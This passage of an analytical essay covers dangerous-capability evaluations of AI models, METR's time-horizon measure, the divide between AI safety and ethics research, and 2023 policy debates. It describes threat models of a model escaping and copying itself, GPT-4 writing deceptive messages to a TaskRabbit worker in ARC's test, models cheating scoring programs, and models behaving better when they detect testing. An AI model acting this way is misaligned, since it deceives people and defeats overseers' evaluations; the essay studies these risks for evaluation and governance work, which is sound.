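A rule of thumb connects the two questions. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, *assuming* that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The developer then has to show that its safeguards are strong and that the model will behave safely, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict how likely misuse is.

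Shevlane and colleagues leave out harms caused by models that do an important job badly. They think existing tests of accuracy and robustness are the most relevant to those harms. Their programme therefore omits much of what algorithm auditors study. They present the programme as an addition to existing tests for bias and toxicity. They hope early findings about dangerous models will stimulate research, as early findings of gender and racial bias did.

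They want evaluations to begin before a model is trained, using smaller models that may give early warning, and to continue at intervals during training, before release and afterwards. Even a model that a company uses only internally might need testing first, because a coding assistant, for example, could insert subtle flaws into the company's software. The earlier the testing takes place, the more outsiders depend on the company, since they may not know that the model exists.

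### Company policies and government institutes

METR prototyped an approach in which a developer decides in advance how it will strengthen its safeguards as tests show its models reaching given levels of capability. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

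These policies gave evaluators something definite to test for. They were also promises that each company wrote, interpreted and could revise for itself. Platforms similarly draft the benchmarks for their own audits under the Digital Services Act. The Act requires those audits, but no law required AI companies to be audited.

Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test advanced models (both have since changed their names). Officials could bring expertise in security and weapons that a non-profit would struggle to hire, and they had no product to sell. But the institutes could not require companies to provide their models. The press reported that companies had promised the British institute access before release, although the summit's published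 statement on testing contained no specific commitment to provide it.

By the spring of 2024, the public record suggested that companies were making little use of outside evaluators. METR had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their releases in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. Google DeepMind was the main exception. It shared a model with the British institute, though apparently only minimally, and let a few outside groups query an early Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks with the safety filters turned down or off. Companies also hired individual experts for red teaming, but an expert who spends ten hours trying to provoke a model can't replace a team that has spent thousands of hours building its tests.

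Companies faced practical difficulties in giving outsiders access. Anthropic said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support, and it is hard to keep an unreleased model running securely for outsiders while a company is rebuilding its own systems. Shevlane and colleagues had also argued that nothing could replace internal testing, because a company's researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. That is a good reason to test internally as well, but it doesn't justify denying outsiders access. One proposal at the time was to give at least one person at METR access to a model whenever ten people at the company could use it.

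This finding is now out of date. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major models before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* included third-party assessments of the model's autonomous capabilities. METR has since carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no funding from AI companies but uses large amounts of free access to their models. By late 2026 its work also covered evidence from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact the published version.

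### From threat model to decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. To self-proliferate, for example, an AI model would have to escape from the computer it runs on, earn money, rent servers and run copies of itself on them. If every step is necessary, a model that reliably fails at one of them can't complete the sequence alone. But Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, a hired worker or another AI system may supply a missing ability, so an evaluator who finds that a model fails at one step also has to ask how easily it could get help with that step.

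The evaluator then needs tasks that represent those steps. Running the whole sequence for real would be reckless, since a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. Even modest tests can affect bystanders. When ARC tested GPT-4, it used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs. The tasks should range widely in difficulty, so that scores begin to rise well before the model becomes dangerous. Most should also stay private, because a developer that trains its model on the test, deliberately or not, gets a good but meaningless result. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

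The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how its staff do this when they measure skill at software work. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps. They use a small set of practice tasks to choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the real test on a separate, larger set, so that they don't tune the scaffold to the answers, and give the model six attempts at each task. Afterwards they check whether the model ran out of its allowance of text, which would make it look weaker than it is, and whether it cheated the scoring program, which would make it look stronger. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and a company in a hurry to release may not want to wait.

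The result has to be compared with a threshold, the level of ability at which the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. A careful company acts before the model reaches that level, for two reasons. First, elicitation never brings out everything a model can do. GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps improved its performance considerably. Even an evaluator who made no mistakes would have underestimated it before then. Second, models keep improving between tests, through further training or better tools.

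The last step is deciding how to respond to the test results. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that a developer with a worrying result could study the cause, change the training method, train a smaller model, restrict the release or delay it. They thought that in a mature system a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. In 2023 and 2024, outside evaluators supplied evidence, but the company decided what to do.

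### Best performance and ordinary behaviour

Algorithm auditors would regard much of this elicitation as tampering. An auditor of the invented retailer wants to know how the model treats 2,000 real applications under the retailer's actual instruction. If the auditor rewrote the instruction until the model discriminated, the result would not explain why the real applicants were rejected. The auditor is estimating how often the model discriminates in normal use, which calls for a representative sample.

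Frontier-risk evaluators try to find out whether a model can do something dangerous at all. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in 999 conversations out of 1,000 behaves excellently on average, but a patient attacker needs only the one conversation in which it helps. A typical sample of users would probably not include such an attacker. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without the usual refusals, and Shevlane and colleagues warn that testing the finished product may reveal little about the abilities that safety training hides.

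One confirmed success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough. Only the quality of the evaluator's effort helps to tell which. The testing software alone can have a large effect. When METR (2026) ran the same tasks on the same models with two different sets of testing software, GPT-4o could handle tasks 9.2 minutes long with the older software and 6.0 minutes long with the newer. Some of that gap is noise, but METR judged that GPT-4o really had done better with the older software.

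Alignment evaluations are closer to an auditor's work because they test what a model tends to do. They need to cover a wide range of ordinary and unusual situations. Shevlane and colleagues expected them to be the hardest to build, partly because a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

### Measuring ability in human working time

A threshold needs a scale, and ordinary benchmarks are poor scales because models soon score close to 100% on them and scores on different tests can't be compared. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale that people can picture, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time.

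The METR researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest took a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files was a shell script. One of about an hour was to write a program that converts data between formats, and one of eight hours was to make a financial-testing tool run much faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 timed attempts. The researchers then ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted this formula to its successes and failures:

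p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the model completes the task, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, which is why h is called the 50% horizon. The formula uses logarithms so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty.

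For example, a hypothetical model might have a horizon of 120 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 30-minute task is a quarter as long as the horizon, so with base-2 logarithms the expression in brackets is log₂ 4, or 2. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77.

| Time the task takes a human | Model's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
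| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

This model's 80% horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. An employer who needs dependable work would care more about the 80% figure. For someone assessing misuse, even the 14% in the bottom row could matter, because an attacker may be able to try repeatedly and keep whatever works.

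The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling roughly every 207 days. It measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, though people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. METR notes that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are also for people new to the job. On a few tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

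### The measure in 2026

Models improved faster than METR could write long tasks. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Only 31 of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. In March, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she did not take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

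An interval that wide can exceed a safety margin. For example, a company might consider a 40-hour horizon dangerous, and allow for better scaffolds that raise the horizon by half and for one doubling before its next test. It would then need to act at about 13 hours (40 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 2). A model measured at 12 hours would just pass, even though the interval around Opus 4.6's estimate ran from well below 13 hours to well above 40.

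By May the test was close to its limit. METR said that it could not measure reliably above 16 hours, just as Claude Mythos Preview reached that range. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In November METR published results from a revised suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Models' judgment lagged behind these gains, and when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's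 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They present this as a question of construct validity, the idea that fairness researchers had brought into the field.

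A horizon measured on software tasks is also a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR (2026) put horizons for using a computer by sight 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. An evaluator worried about biological weapons would need entirely different tasks.

### Forecasts that nobody can check

Fairness researchers can compare a health-risk score with patients' later health, but nobody can check a dangerous-capability score in this way because no such catastrophe has occurred. If a company withholds a model because of its score and no disaster follows, outsiders cannot tell whether the evaluator prevented one or raised a false alarm. Critics can fairly ask why anyone should trust a threshold that no outcome has confirmed, especially when auditors can point to people whom existing systems have already harmed.

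Aircraft engineers have for decades had to assess the risk of disasters too rare to observe in testing. Shevlane and colleagues briefly compare AI developers to makers of drugs, cars and airliners, who also have to assess the risks of new products. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would need some 270 years to accumulate that many hours, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the rate by waiting. Engineers instead identify the smaller failures that together would cause the disaster, measure how often each one happens, and calculate how often they would coincide. They also require a wing to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

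A threat model divides a disaster into steps in much the same way, and evaluators can check some of those steps against real-world evidence. For example, they can test whether a model that does well on hacking exercises also finds flaws in real software. METR used to list discovering new cybersecurity exploits among the things AI would probably do one day, but removed it because AI systems can now do it. The forecast about this ability was right, but that doesn't confirm the forecast of catastrophe.

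The analogy is weaker when it comes to setting numerical thresholds. Aircraft engineers know how often a pump fails because they have watched thousands of similar pumps. A new AI model may differ from its predecessor in ways nobody has measured, and a human attacker, unlike a failing pump, will deliberately choose whichever route the evaluator overlooked. The engineers' reply therefore justifies testing the steps separately and leaving a margin, but it can't justify a particular threshold with nearly as much confidence as a wing test provides. Aviation also learned a great deal from crashes and near misses. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report alarming test results to one another and to regulators, which would let evaluators learn from near misses before serious harm occurs.

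## Separate authors, funders and conferences, 2020 to 2025

### Counting who writes with whom

Frontier-risk evaluators asked different questions from the auditors and fairness researchers who came before them, but the groups could still have worked together. To find out whether they did, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who had written papers with whom in two broad fields, "AI safety" and "AI ethics". Safety includes frontier-risk evaluation, along with technical work on making models reliable and controllable. Ethics includes fairness research and algorithm auditing.

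Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They then searched the papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "red teaming" and "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias" and "algorithmic audit". Many of the matches were irrelevant, so they used a language model to check each one and kept only papers whose main topic was safety or ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

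Each paper's score was the number of safety keywords it matched divided by the total it matched from both lists. A paper counted as pure safety only if it scored 1 and as pure ethics only if it scored 0, so one with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored 0.75 and counted as mixed. Each author's score used the same formula, applied to all their papers together.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
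|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

### What the 83.1% figure means

Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, by the share of co-authorship links that join two people from the same field. They put it at 83.1%, leaving out authors with a single paper. It was 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors.

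The overall figure (83.1%) is higher than those for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) because a link between the fields counts against both fields but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the fields, there must be about 277 within safety (73.5% of 377) and 214 within ethics (68.2% of 314). Of these 591 links, 491 stay inside a field, which is 83.1%. If the same people had chosen their co-authors without regard to field, only about half the links would have done so.

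But this arithmetic works when every author belongs to one field or the other, which leaves no place for the 51% whose work is mixed. Roytburg and Miller seem to have either excluded those authors or assigned each to one field, but they don't say which. If they excluded them, the 83.1% covers only specialists and omits the people most likely to connect the fields.

The method also creates some of the agreement it finds. When two people write a paper on racial bias together, that paper both links them and gives each an ethics score. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the authors, but shuffling removes both this built-in agreement and any real preference, so the check can't distinguish between them.

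The 51% also calls for some caution because the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability". A fairness researcher who once studied how to explain loan refusals could therefore count as a mixed author without ever having considered catastrophic risk.

### The people who connect the fields

According to the paper's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the paper's table gives this figure for authors, not papers. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

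Their table supports this only weakly. When the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled so that they mean nothing, the top 5% still lie on 86.4% of the chains, because a few prolific people hold together almost any network of co-authors. Leclerc goes further in *Closing the Gap*, a widely sourced commentary on the study, saying that connectivity between the fields drops to zero without the top 1% of authors. But only the share of chains that pass through the top 1% drops to zero when the 100 best-connected authors are removed. The other chains remain, and the same drop occurs with shuffled labels.

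The distances between researchers are more informative. These are the percentages of pairs that a chain of at most five co-authorships connects:

| Pair | Connected |
|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 23.6% |
| Two ethics researchers | 15.0% |
| One of each | 16.9% |

The last figure is below the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect by chance, and they present this shortfall as evidence of a schism. Yet a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are slightly more likely to be connected than two ethics researchers are. On these numbers, ethics researchers are only loosely connected to one another, while safety researchers are more closely connected.

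That may be partly because the study counts both auditors and fairness researchers as "ethics", which also means it can't show how far apart those two groups are. It leaves out company reports, preprints and forum posts, where frontier-risk evaluators publish much of their work, so it can include little from METR or Apollo Research. In 2021, *AI Development for the Public Interest* noted that AI safety had no independent conference and relied on workshops at larger ones.

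### How often the fields discuss each other

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from FAccT and AIES with 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how far it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored below 3 on both scales and were classed as "disengaged". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

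A low score doesn't show deliberate refusal, which is how Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement. Someone writing about bias in loan decisions has little reason to bring up engineered epidemics. Only 32 papers rejected the other field's framing outright. Ethics papers were about four times as likely to do this as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers more often tried to combine the two sets of concerns.

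Of the 59 papers that seriously combined safety and ethics, 38 came from the safety side and 21 from the ethics side. Thirteen of the safety papers discussed public oversight, which includes audits and incident reporting, compared with only one of the ethics papers. Safety researchers who drew on ethics were thus quite often interested in what auditors do.

### Forums, donors and deadlines

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) offer a social explanation in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe the people around AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority.

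Ahmed and colleagues studied four places where the community forms: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. This student can spend a whole career in the field without meeting an algorithm auditor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a warning about monoculture from their study and proposes that researchers publish enough of their materials for outsiders to challenge their claims.

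Safety researchers also had practical reasons to avoid conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. "Three months at the frontier is like three years" elsewhere, he said. Most academics also considered AI safety "very fringe" until recently, according to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at machine-learning conferences, including that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

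Donors reinforced the pattern. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily on longtermist projects through the FTX Future Fund, until his exchange went bankrupt. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. METR has hired from frontier AI companies and from Coefficient and other organisations close to effective altruism. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, which criticises these ties.

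Leclerc argues that the fields are divided because they have different funders. By his figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 60% of outside funding for AI safety in 2024, while universities, government agencies and progressive foundations paid for work on ethics. A proposal to study racial bias with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, would suit neither kind of funder. This is plausible, and it would explain why so few papers are mixed. But his claim that the researcher who does both "basically doesn't exist" is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's 2,328 mixed authors. His largest example on the ethics side, a $500 million programme by ten foundations, dates from October 2025, too late to have influenced the papers in their study. People with different concerns will also seek different donors anyway, so the match between funders and fields doesn't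 show which caused the other.

Company ties are harder to compare because, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, hardly anyone has studied ethics research the way Ahmed and colleagues studied safety research. Fairness researchers certainly had such ties. Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru, for example, both worked at Google, which later pushed them out over a paper about large language models. The paper was soon at the centre of a public quarrel.

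### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, days after GPT-4 came out, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization", and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. It also called for independent outside experts to audit AI development and for "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem", both of which auditors had wanted for years.

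The letter calling for an AI pause cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* first among its evidence that AI posed profound risks. Gebru and Mitchell had lost their jobs over the paper, which they wrote with the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major and presented at FAccT in 2021. All four objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They attributed the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" in the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded after leaving Google. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability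 and exploitative labour practices.

Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." The article, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, also reported that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the letter's publisher. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* agreed with the letter that misinformation, effects on jobs and safety were risks, but argued that it had misdescribed each of them.

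On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* noted that few people from the leading laboratories had signed the March letter. This time the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In a post quoted by Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bender compared them to people shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, wasted energy and biased systems. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told Fast Company Middle East that the signatories were among the few people with the power to stop what they were warning about.

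By the end of the year, *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) described an emerging "identity-based conflict" between people concerned with existing harms and those concerned with future ones. In October, however, the Future of Life Institute had joined Encode Justice, a progressive campaign group, in a letter asking for three US policies to address both kinds of harm.

### The distraction argument

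The critics' main charge in 2023 was that talk of catastrophe takes attention from people whom AI is already harming. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. AI systems are harming people now.
2. The catastrophic risks are speculative.
3. Money, talent and attention are limited, so present harms lose whatever catastrophic risks gain.
4. AI companies encourage the shift because it draws scrutiny away from things they could change today.
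5. Researchers and governments should therefore put present harms first.

Hardly anyone disputes that AI is harming people now. Scientific American listed wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. The Center for AI Safety itself named bias and misinformation among the urgent risks.

Calling the catastrophic risks speculative was fair in 2023, when OpenAI used the same word for the idea that GPT-4 might copy itself. It is less fair now that models have some of the abilities evaluators were watching for, even though no catastrophe has followed. But the argument that these risks get too large a share of the attention doesn't really depend on their being speculative, because a person can take them seriously and still agree with it.

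It then matters whether one cause gains at the other's expense. This is most plausible where both need a fixed resource, such as a legislature's time or a regulator's staff. The inspectors who enforced New York's hiring law, for example, already checked few employers and could not easily have spared anyone for other work.

The case is weaker for research. The number of safety and ethics papers in Roytburg and Miller's study rose from 510 in 2020 to 1,871 in 2024, and over the whole period there were slightly more ethics papers than safety papers. Ethics research might have grown faster without the competition, but safety research did not displace it. The case is weakest for donations. Effective altruists were paying for malaria nets and deworming before they turned to AI, and a donor who lost interest in AI catastrophes would probably return to causes like those before paying for audits of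 hiring software. The letters also did not stop lawmakers from dealing with present harms. New York City began enforcing its law on hiring software in July 2023, and the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024.

The critics' best evidence about the companies' motives is the difference in who signed the two letters. Few people at the leading laboratories signed the call for a six-month pause, which would have set the laboratories back considerably, but their chief executives signed the May statement, which called for no specific action. This difference justifies suspicion of a company that warns about its own product and keeps building it, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

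Even if all four steps held, the conclusion would still require comparing how much harm an extra hour or dollar would prevent on each side, and neither camp can make that comparison with any confidence. Some remedies also avoid the choice. Legal liability for developers, for example, would cover both discriminatory and dangerous products.

I think the argument is right about headlines and legislative hearings, where one story does displace another, and mostly wrong about research and donations.

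### Proposals an engineer can use

The safety side's own complaint is that critics of AI ask for "justice" or "inclusivity", and an engineer can't tell from this what to change in the model or its training. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. They support it by citing studies of AI ethics in practice, including Munn's *The uselessness of AI ethics* (2023), rather than safety researchers.

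The complaint has some force, because the word "inclusive" doesn't specify which change to make. Suppose the invented retailer tells its engineers to make the screening model "inclusive". They could equalise interview rates, equalise error rates, or stop rewarding an unbroken work history. Those changes would help different applicants, and, as Chouldechova showed for risk scores, meeting one definition of fairness can rule out another.

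But much work on ethics is specific enough for engineers to implement, such as Sweeney's proposed check on Google's advertisements and the repairs to the toxicity classifier. Other proposals are not meant for engineers. A city council can ban police from using face recognition, or give rejected applicants a right to appeal, without anyone having to define justice mathematically.

Safety advocates have also made demands that are hard to program. The pause letter's signatories wanted AI systems to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is no easier to program than inclusivity. Mitchell also complained that nobody could say what counted as "more powerful than GPT-4". METR's time horizon, published two years later, was one attempt to provide a scale for comparing how powerful models are.

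## Regulators ask which harms count, 2023 to 2025

### One set of questions for everybody

The three groups rarely wrote papers together, but in 2023 an American agency put the same questions to all of them. On 13 April, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, published 34 questions about using audits, assessments and certificates to hold AI companies to account. Anyone could answer until 12 June, and NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 written comments.

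NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) counts about 1,250 comments from individuals and about 175 from organisations. Of the organisations' comments, 48% (roughly 84) came from companies and trade associations, 37% (roughly 65) from advocacy groups, and 15% (roughly 26) from universities and other research bodies.

Most of the individuals were worried about something other than bias or catastrophe. The agency's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) found that about 47% of them objected to AI companies' use of copyrighted work. *The need for trust*, an analysis of the same comments by the AI company Imbue, found that jobs and copyright came up much more often than discrimination or uncontrollable systems. People who answer a government notice are not a random sample, and artists had a strong reason to write in. Still, neither side of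 the argument about bias and catastrophe could claim that the public shared its priorities.

### What each group answered

In its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023), Data & Society, a non-profit research institute in New York, argued much as algorithm auditors do. Fairness researchers were well represented in the comment from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (2023). On the frontier side, Thornton, Schuett and colleagues wrote *Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford.

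| | Data & Society | Center for Information Technology Policy | Thornton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should assess | Developers, contractors and outsiders, under a federal agency that consults the public | Many kinds of assessor, each with different access | Independent experts whom the company does not choose alone |
| Which harms come first | Those people already suffer, such as lost benefits and biased policing | Consequential decisions based on unreliable predictions, as well as bias | Dangerous capabilities, misalignment and untruthfulness, in addition to existing harms |
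| What counts as proof | Public documents that affected people can contest | Reproducible evidence that the system suits its purpose | Benchmarks, attempts to provoke harm, and open-ended research |

Data & Society separated audits from impact assessments. An audit checks whether a system works as its developer, a contract or a standard says it should, while an assessment examines how the system affects the people around it. For example, an audit might confirm that benefits software applies its formula correctly without examining what happens to a disabled claimant whose support the software cuts. This meaning of "audit" is much narrower than the one Birhane and colleagues later used, and it explains why an institute that cares about accountability described audits as largely technical exercises. Data & Society wrote that "harm must be assessed from the ground up", because if people can't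 describe their own experience of a system, the industry will describe it for them. It also wanted reviews to happen while a developer could still change the design. Its model was American environmental law, under which federal funding for a building project can trigger a review.

The Princeton researchers were more interested in whether the products worked at all. They mainly criticized the use of software to predict what will happen to a person and make decisions based on the prediction, as courts and child-welfare agencies do. Such software could err equally often for every racial group and still be too inaccurate to justify a decision about anyone. They also warned of data leakage, in which developers test a model on data it was trained on. By their count, it affected hundreds of papers in dozens of disciplines.

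Thornton and colleagues considered only large general-purpose models, which they said already caused harm. Their first example was discrimination against certain groups. They noted that others had already listed fairness, robustness, explainability and accuracy as criteria for audits, and named three more that deserved attention: dangerous capabilities, alignment and truthfulness. They meant these as additions, but a regulator that had staff for only three tests and chose these would not be testing for discrimination.

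They were also the most explicit that failing to provoke a harmful behaviour gives auditors "some evidence" of safety but no guarantee. The Alignment Research Center, which had tested GPT-4, went further. In its own comment, as quoted by Goodman, it wrote that auditors need the resources to simulate what a criminal could do after stealing the model.

The submissions had more in common than that spring's public quarrel suggested. All three recommended that people outside the company examine its systems. The Princeton and Oxford comments drew on the same paper, which proposes three layers of audit, covering the company's governance, the model, and each product built on the model. One of its authors, Jakob Mökander, signed the Princeton comment, and another, Jonas Schuett, signed the Oxford one. In that scheme, the product audit covers the invented retailer's biased screening, and the model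 audit covers help with a biological weapon. Nobody has to declare either harm unimportant, although a government still has to decide which layer to pay for first.

Among the AI companies that answered, Anthropic said in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) that no robust and comprehensive process existed for evaluating advanced systems, and recommended compulsory adversarial testing before release. OpenAI supported licences for future models more capable than any already shown to be safe. Engine, which speaks for start-ups, argued that licences would protect the companies that already had them with a "regulatory moat". The US Chamber of Commerce put the price of an audit in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Consumer Reports (2023) thought audits could help only if clear legal standards were enforced, and New York's experience with its hiring law suggests the same.

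### What the agency adopted

NTIA's March 2024 report made eight recommendations. The strongest was that federal agencies should require independent evaluations, as needed, of AI that poses a high risk of harming "rights or safety". That phrase covered both the auditors' concern with rights and the frontier-risk evaluators' concern with safety, and the report did not rank the two. Its list of harms includes inaccuracy, discrimination, workplace surveillance and obstacles to human control.

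Goodman borrowed from each side on other questions. The report's checklist for an audit begins with whether the system is fit for purpose, which was the Princeton researchers' concern. Civil-society groups had argued that companies should have to prove their products harmless, and the report also said that developers should be responsible for proving that their systems work as claimed. *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2023), by the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, opens with a similar demand. From the frontier side, Goodman took evaluation before release, for some models, and the observation that auditors need different access to assess different harms. Inputs and outputs may be enough to show unlawful discrimination, but assessing how a criminal could misuse an advanced model may require much more.

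The report was more tentative about risks that come from a model itself than about risks from a particular use. It noted two ways of deciding which systems deserve extra scrutiny, by their use or by the model's capability. It said that it is difficult to call a system high-risk outside a specific use, and recommended assessments tailored to how people deploy the system. Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, told reporters that high risk would look different from sector to sector, according to Axios' *NTIA calls for high-risk AI audits* (2024). That approach suits hiring, lending and medicine, which have their own regulators, but no existing regulator covers a model that could help with an attack on any sector. The report described the purpose of licensing such models as addressing "alleged catastrophic risks", and used no such adjective for discrimination.

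The recommendations were not binding. According to a March 2026 update to *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* (Werner, 2024), a note from the audit firm BABL AI, the Trump administration has since taken a different direction.

### NIST's lists of harms

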